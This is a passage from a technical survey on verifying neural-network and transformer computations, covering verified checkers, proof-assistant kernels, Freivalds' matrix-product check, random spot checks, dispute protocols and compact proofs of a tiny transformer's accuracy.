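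| Benchmark | Operations | HOL4 | Coq | CakeML binary | OCaml binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ballBeam | 7 | 89 s | 3.5 s | under 0.01 s | 0.02 s |
| himmilbeau | 26 | 65 s | 4.1 s | 0.02 s | 0.03 s |
| turbine | 82 | 4,096 s | 19 s | 0.25 s | 0.11 s |
| traincar4 | 269 | 17,429 s | 117 s | 1.10 s | 0.77 s |

These times are measured. The himmilbeau and traincar4 rows contain the shortest and longest HOL4 times of the 18 benchmarks. On traincar4, the CakeML binary is about 16,000 times as fast as HOL4 and 106 times as fast as Coq (derived). Coq is much faster than HOL4, probably because it runs the check on its virtual machine. The verified binary takes 43% longer than the unverified OCaml one (derived), so the verified compiler doesn't slow the check much here.

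Compiling the checker into a verified binary took about 90 minutes, but this is needed only once. The program that reads the certificate file is unverified in both binaries, and a mistake in it could make FloVer check a different claim from the one in the file.

FloVer also exposed a bug in Daisy, the tool that produced the certificates. Before accepting a division, Daisy checked that the exact denominator could not be zero, but did not check whether rounding could make it zero.

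Even the verified binary is slow. It handles about 245 operations per second on traincar4, far below the central kernel rate of 10⁵ multiply-adds per second (derived), partly because FloVer stores bounds as exact fractions and recomputes some ranges instead of saving them. At this speed, checking error bounds for one token of the billion-parameter transformer would take about three months (derived), so a checker for large models has to use machine-sized integers and arrays.

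### Growing fractions in Dandelion

Exact fractions caused worse problems in Becker, Darulova and colleagues' *Dandelion* (2022). Dandelion confirms that a polynomial stays within a stated distance of a function such as the exponential, which softmax uses. It first replaces the function with a longer Taylor polynomial, whose error it can bound, and then bounds the difference between the two polynomials.

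That difference is greatest at an end of the interval or where its derivative is zero. An untrusted program guesses the zeros, and Dandelion checks that none are missing by using a Sturm sequence. The sequence starts with a polynomial and its derivative, and each later entry is the remainder from dividing the previous two, with its sign reversed. Counting the sign changes in the sequence at each end of the interval and subtracting one count from the other gives the number of zeros in between.

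Starting from x⁴ + 3x³ + 5x + 7, the sequence continues (derived):

- 4x³ + 9x² + 5
- (27/16)x² − (15/4)x − 97/16
- −(4384/81)x − 16832/243
- −450675/300304

Each division multiplies coefficients by fractions and then subtracts numbers with different denominators, so the numerators and denominators keep getting longer. Reducing a fraction helps only if its numerator and denominator have a common factor. In this example, one-digit coefficients grow to six digits in three divisions. Dandelion's polynomials come from Taylor series cut off after 32 terms, so their sequences can be about ten times as long and start with much longer numbers.

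Arithmetic on long numbers is especially slow in HOL4 because it stores a number as a term with a node for each binary digit and calculates by kernel inferences. Multiplying two 10,000-bit numbers (assumed) by the schoolbook method takes about 100 million single-bit steps (derived). Becker and colleagues found that a single multiplication could take up to 6 hours, so they moved the second phase to a CakeML binary. The phase takes an average of 20 to 296 seconds there, depending on the function (measured).

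Faster code does not stop the polynomials from growing. For the exponential of sin(x − 1), they became so large that even the binary did not finish within 24 hours. A better method can help more than compilation. CoqInterval, a Coq package that combines interval arithmetic with Taylor polynomials, confirmed 87 of 90 test certificates in about 2 seconds each, while Dandelion confirmed 71 (measured).

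An integer forward pass avoids this growth by rounding after each layer. It needs only one table of exponentials per model, so even Dandelion's running time of minutes would be acceptable.

### Marabou's proofs in Imandra

FloVer and Dandelion deal with arithmetic. Marabou, a solver for neural networks, proves claims, like the bounds in the previous section, about every input in a box. It searches for an input that violates the claim, and if there is none, it can produce a certificate. Such certificates are useful because network verifiers make mistakes, and participants in the annual verification competitions have repeatedly reported wrong results, according to *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025).

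Marabou's own certificate checker is a C++ program that uses floating point, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out. Rounding could therefore make it accept a bad certificate. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2025) presents a replacement that uses exact arithmetic. Imandra is a proof assistant whose functions also run as programs.

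Their example network has inputs x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1 and three neurons:

- f₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂)
- f₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- y = 2f₂ − f₁

Suppose the claim is that y never reaches 1.5. The certificate splits the problem into two cases, depending on whether x₂ − x₁ is negative.

If it is negative, f₂ is 0. The certificate then adds up expressions that would all have to be zero or positive if y could reach 1.5:

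(2f₂ − f₁ − y) + 2(0 − f₂) + f₁ + (y − 1.5) = −1.5

The first bracket is zero by the definition of y, and the other terms can't be negative. But all the variables cancel and leave a negative number, so this case is impossible. The multipliers, here 1, 2, 1 and 1, are the Farkas certificate, named after a classical theorem about systems of linear inequalities.

If x₂ − x₁ is zero or positive, f₂ equals x₂ − x₁. Since f₁ is at least 2x₁ + x₂, y is at most x₂ − 4x₁, which never exceeds 1. A similar list of multipliers turns this argument into a sum of −0.5 (derived). Finding such multipliers requires a linear solver, but they can be checked with only multiplication and addition.

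In a larger network, each case may need further splits, so the certificate is a tree with a Farkas certificate at every leaf. The checker confirms that each split matches a ReLU in the network or divides one variable's range at a fixed value. It then tightens the bounds for the two branches and checks both. By the soundness theorem, if the checker accepts the tree, no assignment of values satisfies the network's equations, the bounds and the ReLU conditions together. The proof is by induction on the tree. At a leaf, a solution would make the sum both negative and non-negative. At a split, every solution falls into at least one of the two branches.

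Desmartin and colleagues tested the checker on certificates under 5 MB from two small networks. Both checkers accepted all of them.

| Network | Certificates | Marabou's search | C++ checker | Imandra checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance, 137 ReLUs | 276 | 5.40 s | 0.003 s | 24.64 s |
| Robot navigation, 32 ReLUs | 180 | 5.62 s | 0.03 s | 26.72 s |

The times are measured averages. The Imandra checker takes about 8,000 times as long as the C++ one on the first network and 900 times as long on the second (derived). It is even slower than the search, although checking should be easier. Desmartin and colleagues attribute the slowness mainly to exact arithmetic and the use of lists.

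Verified checkers can be faster than that. *Certified Knowledge Compilation with Application to Formally Verified Model Counting* (2025) measured a verified checker for a different kind of logical proof. Its median time was 3.54 times that of an unverified prototype, and the ratio didn't grow with proof size.

For a transformer, the number of cases is a bigger obstacle than the checker's speed. A tree that splits on k neurons can have 2ᵏ leaves, and the billion-parameter transformer has about 131,000 hidden feed-forward neurons per token (derived). Marabou also can't yet produce certificates for smooth functions such as the exponential in softmax. To keep the certificates simple, Desmartin and colleagues switched off a shortcut for tightening bounds that Marabou needs on larger networks. Their checker implements the shortcut, but they have not yet proved it sound.

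### A forward pass at processor speed

A checker that only recomputes an integer forward pass has no such explosion of cases. If a plain C program takes 3 processor cycles per multiply-add (assumed) and verification makes it 3.54 times as slow, the checker does about 3 × 10⁸ multiply-adds per second on a 3 GHz core (derived). Vector instructions, which process many small numbers at once, could raise this to about 10¹¹ (assumed), but someone would have to verify the code that uses them.

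| 1,000-token pass, one core | Kernel, unpacked | Kernel, packed | Verified program | With vector instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 120 days, $170 | 14 hours, $0.87 | 57 minutes, $0.06 | 10 seconds, under $0.01 |
| Kimi K3 | 33 years, $17,000 | 2 months, $85 | 4 days, $6 | 17 minutes, $0.02 |

All times and prices are derived from the same core-hour price as before. The verified program is about 3,000 times as fast as an unpacked kernel check, but only about 15 times as fast as a packed one. On the matrix products alone, it is no faster than the packed check, because GMP already gives the kernel about the same rate. Its advantage over the packed check comes from exponentials, rounding and other steps that the kernel has to do one value at a time. For the smaller model, those steps would take the compiled program about 15 seconds instead of 12.6 hours.

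The verified program's advantage over the kernel is much greater for floating point, where packing doesn't help. If, as before, simulating floating point makes the work 25 times as slow (assumed), checking 1,000 tokens of Kimi K3 would cost about $145 with the verified program and $430,000 in the kernel (derived).

With vector instructions, checking a billion tokens a day on Kimi K3 would cost about $17,000, compared with $85 million for packed kernel checks (derived). This is the first method so far that makes routine recomputation of a large model's output look affordable.

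Compiled Lean code may save less time. Szeider's tool uses it to check SAT solver certificates and returns a theorem. On one 276 MB certificate, the tool used about 15 times the processor time of the fastest verified external checker in the comparison (measured). If the same factor applied to a forward pass, checking the smaller model's pass would take about 14 hours, at least as long as a packed check in the kernel (derived). The theorem would also depend on an extra axiom. A forward pass is more regular than a SAT certificate, so the real factor could be quite different.

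Compiled Lean can still handle very large inputs. Szeider streamed 174 TB of certificates into it without storing them, and checking a separate certificate of about 500 GB took less than 4 GB of memory (measured). A checker could stream a model's weights in the same way.

Writing verified programs is also getting easier. Lean (2026) reports that a general-purpose AI converted the C compression library zlib to Lean on its own, and proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original. A forward-pass checker is probably a simpler program, though making it fast would take extra proof work.

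### Moving the checker to a graphics processor

A graphics processor could recompute the Kimi K3 pass in about a second at the speed assumed earlier. Programmers also call the programs that run on it kernels, but these are unrelated to a proof assistant's kernel.

A proof about such a program needs a precise model of what each instruction does. *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness* (2026) provides one for PTX, Nvidia's low-level instruction language. Thousands of threads run at once, so the proof must also rule out races, in which the result depends on which thread reaches a memory location first. Existing tools such as GPUVerify and Faial can prove that a program has no races, but a program without races can still compute the wrong matrix product.

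Volta, another tool covered in the same paper, can prove that two GPU programs for machine learning are equivalent. It requires the program's execution path and memory accesses to be known in advance. An ordinary matrix product should meet this condition, but a mixture-of-experts router selects at run time which weights to read.

*Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) translates programs in CUDA, Nvidia's programming language, into Lean and compares them with a specification from PyTorch. The translation puts the parallel steps in sequence, so a separate argument has to show that running them in parallel gives the same result. The paper uses VerCors, a tool for verifying parallel programs, to check memory safety.

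Integer arithmetic makes the task easier, because the threads can add their partial sums in any order. But the proof would still have to cover the instructions the hardware executes. Nvidia's software translates PTX into those instructions, and there appears to be no verified compiler for this step comparable to CakeML's. Users would also have to trust the driver and the model of the processor's matrix units.

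### The kernel never sees the run

The kernel doesn't check the checker's execution, however fast the checker is. In Lean, the tactic now runs the computation and, if the answer is true, adds an axiom stating that it is true (Breitner 2026, *Heads up*). Lean's developers made this change so that every native computation has its own axiom, which users can see when they list what a theorem depends on. Independent kernels can't check the computation because they don't have Lean's compiler.

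A fair objection is that this gives up the main benefit of a proof assistant. The kernel has checked the proof that acceptance implies the claim, but the acceptance itself is added as an axiom. If the compiled program returned true where reduction would give false, that axiom would make the logic inconsistent and every statement provable. A CakeML binary is even further from a Lean kernel proof because its soundness theorem is in HOL4. To use its result in Lean, someone has to add it by hand and make sure that both systems define the model in the same way.

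The objection is logically correct, but the practical difference is smaller than it implies, because a kernel is also a program that someone has to trust. While working on lean4lean, Carneiro (2025) found a soundness bug through formal verification, which led to a fix. The official Lean kernel is written in C++ and calls GMP for large-number arithmetic, whereas CakeML's proofs cover both its compiler and its large-number library. A CakeML checker can therefore depend on less unverified code than the official Lean kernel does. This advantage is weaker for anyone who has the computing resources to run the check in con-leche or con-ron, two verified kernels that now also ship with Lean.

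The axiom is also less dangerous than the earlier one for cryptographic proofs, because it covers one finite computation instead of every claim that a verifier accepts. If the answer is right, the kernel could in principle have proved the axiom by reduction.

Users can avoid the axiom by stating the theorem as "if this checker accepts these data, the claim holds". The kernel can check a full proof of this statement, and each reader can decide whether to trust a reported run or repeat it on a different machine with a different compiler. Readers can also recheck any layer they doubt in the kernel. For the billion-parameter model, this takes about 3 seconds per token for each layer with packing (derived).

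The loss of confidence therefore depends mostly on the compiler. With a CakeML binary and a verified parser, the loss is small for someone who wants to know whether one particular output is correct. With `native_decide`, it is larger but still modest if the checker is short, uses only standard functions, and comes from someone honest. The reference manual advises much stricter checks for proofs that may be malicious, including unreviewed AI-generated ones. Independent kernels are the main defence against such proofs, but they can't check a theorem that relies on native evaluation.

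## What can sampling establish?

A compiled checker still performs every multiply-add, but one that tolerates a small soundness error can skip most of them. It can recompute a random selection of steps, test a whole matrix product with a random combination of its rows, or examine only a step that someone has disputed.

### Random spot checks

Suppose an untrusted program records every result in a forward pass, and a fraction f of these results is wrong. One random check misses the errors with probability 1 − f. If the checks are independent, k of them find at least one error with probability

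1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If a fraction f = 0.001 of the outputs are wrong, checking 2,995 outputs at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error (derived). This number doesn't depend on the size of the pass. In the billion-parameter transformer, each matrix output is a sum of about 2,600 products on average, so recomputing 2,995 outputs takes 77 seconds at the central rate, compared with 119 days for the whole pass (derived).

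Sampling is much less likely to find rare errors. If one operation among ten billion is wrong, 3,000 checks have about a 1 in 3.3 million chance of finding it. A 95% chance would require checking 9.5 billion different operations (derived). Checking larger units doesn't reduce the share of the work that must be checked. A 1,000-token pass through 16 layers has 16,000 combinations of layer and token, and a single wrong operation makes one of them incorrect. A 95% chance of finding it still requires checking 15,200 combinations, or 95% of the work.

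One wrong operation is enough to make the output false. A dishonest program could alter one activation in an early layer and compute everything after it correctly. Nearly all the later values would then differ from the true ones, but each would follow correctly from the recorded values before it, leaving only one error to find. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a system that always proves the first and last pieces of a computation and samples the pieces in between. This prevents tampering with the final scores, but a change in the middle can go undetected unless the sample includes every piece.

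Spot checks are much better at catching a provider that serves a smaller model or rounds the weights more coarsely than promised, because either change makes most of the recorded values wrong. Even if only half were wrong, ten checks would find an error 99.9% of the time (derived).

Sampling can also deter this kind of cheating, even when it covers only a few requests. Yao and colleagues calculate the penalty that makes cheating unprofitable. If audits and outside challenges together catch 5% of false results, and honest providers are never penalised by mistake, the penalty has to exceed about 20 times what the provider saves by cheating (derived). Deterrence protects a service's customers on average, but gives no evidence about an unaudited answer.

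### Freivalds' check

In 1977 Rusins Freivalds found a test for matrix products that catches even a single wrong entry. Let W be a matrix of weights, X a matrix with one column of inputs per token, and Y the claimed product WX. The checker picks a random vector s, with one entry for each row of W, and compares

(sᵀW)X with sᵀY

The brackets matter, because they replace a product of two matrices with products of a vector and a matrix.

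If W is again the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (2, 4), two tokens with inputs (5, 6) and (1, 2) have outputs (21, 34) and (5, 10). With s = (7, 10), sᵀW is (41, 47), and its dot products with the two inputs are 487 and 135. The dot products of s with the outputs are 7·21 + 10·34 = 487 and 7·5 + 10·10 = 135, so the check passes. If Y contained 35 instead of 34, the first output's dot product would be 497 and the check would fail.

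To see how often a false product passes, do the arithmetic modulo a prime p, so that every non-zero number has an inverse, and draw each entry of s evenly from the p possible values. If Y is wrong, the difference WX − Y has a column d with some non-zero entry dᵢ. The check can pass only if

s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + … + sₘdₘ = 0

Once all the entries of s except sᵢ are drawn, exactly one value of sᵢ solves the equation, namely minus the sum of the other terms, divided by dᵢ. A random sᵢ takes that value with probability 1/p, so the soundness error is at most 1/p.

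A matrix product can be checked by multiplying both sides of the equation by a random vector. *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) states that if the vector's entries are drawn from a set S of field elements, a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/|S|, which is 1/2 when the entries can only be 0 or 1. *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products* (Chen, 2026) gives an example in which errors of 1 and −1 cancel because the random vector multiplies them by the same number.

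A kernel can do without the prime p by drawing each entry from the integers between 0 and 2¹²⁷ − 1 and computing exactly. The argument still leaves at most one bad value for sᵢ. For 8-bit weights and inputs, the numbers stay below 170 bits (derived). Computing with them takes little more time than with small numbers, because the kernel spends most of its time handling terms. Exact arithmetic also removes the risk of missing an error because it is a multiple of p.

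The soundness error for all the matrix products in a pass together is at most 2⁻¹²⁷, the same bound as for a single product, as long as the program recorded the pass before anyone drew s. This is because a pass with a wrong product is accepted only if the check of that product misses the error.

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and 1,000 tokens, computing sᵀW takes 16.8 million multiply-adds, and the two remaining products take 4.1 million each.

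| Multiply-adds for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix | 1 token | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Direct computation | 16.8 million | 16.8 billion |
| Freivalds' check | 16.8 million | 25 million |
| Freivalds' check with sᵀW prepared | 8,192 | 8.2 million |

All of these figures are derived. For 1,000 tokens, the check takes about 670 times less work than direct computation. For one token, it saves no work, because computing sᵀW takes as many multiply-adds as computing Wx.

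The check would reduce the time spent on products with weights in the billion-parameter model's 1,000-token pass from 116 days to 4.5 hours at the central rate. Packing alone reduces it to 51 minutes with no chance of error (derived). Combining the two would hardly shorten the packed pass, because exponentials and rounding take up most of its time.

A compiled checker gains more, because it handles those other steps quickly. The verified program from the previous section would take about 2 minutes for the smaller model instead of 57, with most of the 2 minutes spent on attention. For Kimi K3, the time would fall from 4 days to about 3 hours (derived). Most of those 3 hours would be spent computing sᵀW, because the check must read all of every expert's weights, even though each expert handles only about 18 of the 1,000 tokens.

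### Preparing the random vector

Tramèr and Boneh make the check useful for single inputs by computing sᵀW in advance. In their system, an enclave (a protected area of a processor) sends the matrix products to a faster but untrusted graphics processor and checks the results. They measured verified inference at 6 to 20 times the speed of running the whole network in the enclave. Reusing s for many inputs multiplies the soundness error by at most the number of uses.

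This check works only while s stays secret. A server that knows s = (7, 10) can add 10 to the first output and subtract 7 from the second. The false outputs 31 and 27 then pass the check, since 7·31 + 10·27 is also 487. An enclave can keep s secret, but anyone who rechecks a proof file has to see it. A kernel check therefore needs a fresh s for every recorded pass and has to recompute sᵀW each time.

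*Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi et al., 2026) describes a method that requires no secret. It applies a public error-correcting code to the weights in advance. The code spreads any error in the output over a large share of the positions in a longer vector, and the checker looks at a few random positions there. Without the code, a vector s with only a few non-zero entries would make sᵀW quick to compute, but it would check only a few outputs and usually miss a single error.

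If every error affected at least a fifth of the positions (assumed), a check of 100 random positions would miss an error with probability 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about 2 in 10 billion. The check takes about 410,000 multiply-adds for one token and a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, plus the work of encoding the output (derived).

In Merbaum and colleagues' tests, a server computed the matrix products, and a laptop or desktop checked them and did the remaining steps. With the server's help, the laptop and desktop generated text with Qwen3-32B 81 to 270 times as fast as they could alone, and reached 7 to 33 tokens per second with the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 (measured). The server does almost no extra work, but it needs a fast connection to send the results. Someone also has to confirm, once per model, that the encoded weights match the originals. This takes one pass over the weights, and anyone can do it because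 both sets are public.

Freivalds' check and this variant both need access to the weights. *Seal, Then Sample* points out that a commitment to secret weights is not enough, because the checker can't compute sᵀW from it.

### A version without randomness

Wiedermann (2014), in *Fast Nondeterministic Matrix Multiplication via Derandomization of Freivalds' Algorithm*, explains how Korec and Wiedermann removed the chance of error for integer matrices. They choose s = (1, r, r², …) for a single large number r. For a wrong column d, the check then passes only if

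d₁ + d₂r + d₃r² + … = 0

which means that r is a root of a polynomial with the errors as coefficients. By a theorem of Cauchy, every root is smaller in size than 1 + A/|a|, where a is the leading coefficient and A is the size of the largest other one. Here a is a non-zero integer, so |a| is at least 1. Any r greater than the largest possible error is too big to be a root, and a false product can never pass.

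With 8-bit weights and inputs, the outputs of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix are below 2²⁸, so r = 2²⁸ is enough. The last entry of s is then 2 to the power 28 × 4,095, which has almost 115,000 bits. Entry j of sᵀW is column j of W packed in base r, so packing and the deterministic version of Freivalds' check are the same method.

The size of the packed numbers cancels most of the saving. Multiplying the packed columns by the inputs of 1,000 tokens takes 4.1 million multiplications instead of 16.8 billion, but each involves a number 1,792 machine words long. That comes to 7.3 billion word multiplications, only 2.3 times fewer than the direct method (derived). A kernel still benefits because most of its running time is per-term overhead, but a compiled program has little such overhead. In *On Nondeterministic Derandomization of Freivalds' Algorithm*, Künnemann (2018) calls it unrealistic to count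 a multiplication of such long integers as one step.

Wiedermann also proposed a deterministic check with small numbers, which multiplies the error matrix on both sides by the vector (1, r, r², …) and tests several values of r. Künnemann shows that this fails. If the error matrix has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), the result is r − r = 0 for every r, so the check misses the error.

Chen proves that a deterministic check of a matrix product that is right for all real matrices needs essentially as many steps as multiplying them, counting each arithmetic operation or comparison as one step. OpenAI's result of November 2026 is that multiplication takes about n^2.25 steps, so deterministic checking takes about n^0.25 times as many steps as Freivalds' n² check. For n = 4,096, that factor is 8, ignoring constants (derived). Chen's theorem does not rule out checks that work only for integers, such as Korec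 and Wiedermann's. *Matrix Multiplication Verification Using Coding Theory* (Bennett, Gajulapalli and colleagues, 2024) shows that a natural class of deterministic methods also takes as long as multiplication.

A deterministic check can detect a few isolated errors more easily than many. Künnemann gives one for integers that always detects between 1 and n wrong entries in an n by n product, in little more than n² steps. Larger numbers of errors are harder to detect this way because they can cancel each other, but spot checks can find them. If a 4,096 by 4,096 product has more than 4,096 wrong entries, checking about 12,300 random entries finds one with 95% probability and takes 50 million multiply-adds (derived).

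### Settling a dispute

Sampling is unnecessary if someone else has already run the model and got a different answer. Suppose two parties start from the same input and record their whole computations. They compare their states at the halfway point. If the states agree, the first disagreement is in the second half; otherwise it is in the first. Repeating this on the half that contains the disagreement narrows 10¹² operations down to one in 40 rounds (derived), and a referee has to compute only that operation.

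Blockchain developers use this method to settle disputes about computations run off-chain. According to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the first proposal to apply it to large neural networks included no experimental results. Measurements are available for two later systems.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) has several providers run the same program. The providers exchange hashes of their intermediate states to find the step where they diverge, and then the operator within that step, such as a single matrix product. If they disagree about which operator comes next or what its inputs are, a referee can settle this from the model's definition and the hashes. The referee runs the operator only if the providers agree on everything except its result. Running the operator takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed for the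 model.

Honest providers must get identical results, so Arun and colleagues fix the order of every floating-point sum. The measured increase in running time is 58% for a Llama model with one billion parameters on an A100 graphics processor, and 98% for one with eight billion on an A100 with more memory. The client also needs at least two complete runs. It gets the right answer if at least one provider is honest. If all are dishonest, the referee accepts one of their wrong answers.

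Yao and colleagues let a single provider run the model and accept its result unless someone objects within a set time. They allow small differences between graphics processors, so the provider can use ordinary fast software, with a measured added delay of 0.3% on Qwen3-8B. In a dispute, the challenger has to do between 0.39 and 1.24 times the work of a forward pass. The amount varies because some operators take far more computation than others. Finding the disputed operator takes 11 to 13 rounds if each round halves the computation, or about 3 if each round splits it into 12 parts.

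A rounding bound rejects large deviations in the disputed operator's result. If the result is within the bound, a committee runs the operator again and applies tighter limits based on measured differences between processors. These limits raised no false alarms in 1,000 honest runs, but they require an honest majority on the committee. The system also needs at least one honest challenger with enough computing power to run the model, since a wrong result stands if nobody objects or audits it.

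A proof assistant's kernel could be the referee for an integer model. At the central rate, the kernel takes about 53 milliseconds to compute a packed 4,096 by 4,096 matrix product for one token (derived). Disputes therefore need far less kernel time than any other use in this comparison, although the parties themselves have to run the full model.

The kernel would prove that a particular step in one party's record is false. This refutes that record but does not prove the other party's output correct, because the two records may share earlier mistakes. However, the kernel can prove that if at least one of the two records is a correct run, the output of the unrefuted one is N(W, x). The assumption that at least one party is honest is then an explicit hypothesis of the theorem.

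### What the kernel can state after a random check

A spot check produces one kernel theorem for each sampled value. These theorems are as certain as any others, but they don't cover values outside the sample. The kernel can also prove the formula behind the spot check as a fact about counting, with no reference to randomness: if a fraction f of the values is wrong, a fraction (1 − f)ᵏ of all possible sequences of k checks misses every error.

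When Freivalds' check passes, the kernel can prove that either Y = WX or s is a bad vector, meaning one for which a wrong Y passes. At most 1/p of all possible vectors are bad. The kernel can't rule out a bad s without computing the product. Künnemann writes that the check "can never *completely* remove doubts on the correctness".

The logic cannot express that someone drew s at random. In a proof file, s is a list of numbers, and its author may have chosen them to make a false result pass the check. An axiom that every product passing the check with s = (7, 10) is correct would make Lean inconsistent, because (21, 34) and (31, 27) both pass. This contradiction is much easier to find than the one in a similar axiom for cryptographic proofs.

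The statistical conclusion therefore depends on events outside the kernel, because the program must commit to its results before it can predict which values or which s the checker will use. *VeriLLM* (2025) describes a system that draws the audited positions only after all commitments are public. The system uses a verifiable random function, whose output only the holder of the secret key can predict but anyone can check afterwards.

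Deriving the challenge from a hash of the recorded results removes the need for a trusted source of randomness, but it lets a dishonest program retry. The program can change an irrelevant detail, compute a new hash and check whether the new challenge misses the error. If a spot check misses the error 5% of the time, a wrong result will pass after about 20 attempts on average. Freivalds' check with a 31-bit prime raises this to about 2 billion attempts, which is still feasible on an ordinary computer. With a prime near 2¹²⁷, it would take about 2¹²⁷ attempts, which is infeasible (derived).

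Even with a fair draw, the chance that an accepted result is right differs from the detection rate, because it also depends on how many results were faulty to begin with. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 recorded forward passes have errors in 0.1% of their values, and the rest have none (assumed). About 3,000 spot checks on each would catch 95% of the faulty ones, leaving 5 faulty and 900 correct, so 0.6% of the accepted ones would be wrong. If 900 of the 1,000 were faulty, 45 faulty and 100 correct ones would remain, and 31% of the accepted ones would be wrong (derived).

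## How far is one checked pass from a proof about the whole model?

A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (assumed) has 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token prompts, and each checked pass covers one of them. Prompts that start with the same tokens can share work, but each still needs a separate computation for its last token, which takes a billion multiply-adds in the billion-parameter transformer. A billion graphics processors, each doing 10¹⁴ multiply-adds per second, would need about 10³⁶ seconds to do this for every prompt, or 2 × 10¹⁸ times the age of the universe (derived).

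Cheaper checking barely increases the length of prompts that can be checked exhaustively, because each extra token multiplies the cost by 100,000. With the verified program that uses vector instructions, the fastest checker priced so far, checking all two-token prompts would cost about $1,700, all three-token prompts $170 million and all four-token prompts $17 trillion (derived).

A proof about every prompt therefore has to handle enormous numbers of prompts at once. Boxes do this for inputs close to a given one. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) does it for every possible input, but only for a tiny transformer.

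### Every input to a tiny transformer

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one layer with a single attention head, width 32 and no feed-forward block. Each has 8,320 parameters (derived), more than the digit classifier on the ladder of sizes but far fewer than the 784-512-512-10 network. On average, the models get 99.92% of the 64⁴ (16.8 million) possible inputs right (measured).

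The goal is to prove that a model's accuracy over all inputs is at least some number b. Each proof has two parts. A program C takes the weights and returns a number, and a general argument Q shows that this number is no higher than the true accuracy for any weights. A verified checker and its soundness theorem divide the work in the same way. Since Q is short and covers every model of this shape, the length of a proof depends almost entirely on how much computation C does.

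The simplest C runs the model on every input and counts the right answers. Its bound is exact, but the work grows as vᵏ⁺¹·k·d, where v is the vocabulary size, k the input length and d the width.

To find a proof that needs less computation, Gross and colleagues looked at how the trained weights solve the task. The head attends much more to large numbers than to small ones, and copies what it attends to into the output. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention by about 3.4 (measured), so 40 gets about 12 times as much as 38 (derived). The order of the numbers hardly matters, and neither does the path that carries the last number to the output without going through the head.

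The cubic proof uses only part of this. For the input (5, 17, 40, 23), the right answer is 40. The head outputs a weighted average of what it copies from each position, so, roughly speaking, a mix of 5 and 17 can't push the model toward a wrong answer more than the worse of the two would alone. The proof therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. In this example, those inputs include (5, 5, 40, 23) and (17, 17, 40, 23). If the model outputs 40 on all of them, it also outputs 40 on the original.

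C goes through every choice of the three numbers, assumes the worst-case order, and reuses precomputed matrices. The work now grows as v³·k², with k no longer in the exponent. The guaranteed accuracy falls to 95.3%, because C counts an input as a failure whenever it can't rule out failure.

The sub-cubic proofs avoid looping over three numbers. They treat all numbers well below the largest as one case and assume the head copies the most harmful of them. They also bound the head and the direct path separately, which loses information in the same way as interval arithmetic. Suppose one term is y and the other is −y, where y is 0 or 10. The two separate minimums add to −10, although the sum is always 0. Gross and colleagues reduce this loss by moving the average of one term into the other before taking minimums. In the example, both terms become 0 and the bound is exact. In the trained models,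 this step raises the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2%.

The attention scores offer a way to reduce the work further. They form a 64 by 64 table in which one simple pattern, that larger numbers get more attention, was measured to be about 620 times as strong as the next. C can use that pattern alone and add a bound for the remainder.

| Proof | Growth of the work | Operations (estimated) | Guaranteed accuracy (measured) |
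|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | vᵏ⁺¹·k·d | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | v³·k² | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | v²·k² + v²·d | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention | v²·k² + v·d² + v²·d | 2²² | 67.5% |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention and direct path | v²·k² + v·d² + v·d + v²·d | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
| Quadratic treatment of attention | v²·k² + v·d + v²·d | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

Gross and colleagues estimated the operation counts, and the accuracies are averages over the 151 models. Most of the reduction in work comes from the cubic proof, which takes about 4 million times fewer operations than brute force and lowers accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. A further 16-fold reduction lowers accuracy by another 25 points.

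By a direct count, one pass takes about 20,000 multiply-adds, so the cubic proof needs as much arithmetic as about 840 passes (derived). The published figure for brute force implies about 200 times as much work per pass, which would make the cubic proof equivalent to only 4 passes. For an integer version of the model, a kernel running at the central rate could do the cubic proof's arithmetic in about 3 minutes, while brute force would take at least 39 days (derived).

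The method's advantage over brute force grows with input length. With 20 numbers instead of four, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁶ possible inputs, and brute force would take 2¹⁴⁸ operations. The cubic proof still guarantees 88.4% accuracy and runs in under two minutes (measured). It covers about 5 × 10³² inputs for the arithmetic of one forward pass (derived). So a proof can cover vast numbers of inputs with little arithmetic, at least when a person can explain how the model works in a sentence.

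An accuracy guarantee is weaker than a claim about every input. At 95.3%, the model could be wrong on 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs (derived), and someone looking for failures would target those. Because C bounds each group of inputs separately, the same calculation can also cover a different distribution, but this doesn't improve a poor bound on any group.

No proof assistant appears to have checked one of these proofs in full. The paper gives Q as ordinary written mathematics and leaves out the record of running C. C also ran in floating point, while Q is about real numbers, so there is a gap between the two parts. Gross and colleagues leave this gap to future work and expect existing methods to close it. A model that computes with integers would avoid it.

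### Errors that nobody can explain away

The approach fails when small errors combine. The attention table is a product of several matrices, and Gross and colleagues tried simplifying each matrix separately instead of the finished table. The true error stayed small, but the worst-case bound was orders of magnitude larger, and the guaranteed accuracy became trivial. They suspect that often no short explanation exists for why such errors don't build up in a trained network. They suggest replacing worst cases with estimates of typical behaviour, but a kernel couldn't accept those as a proof of the original claim.

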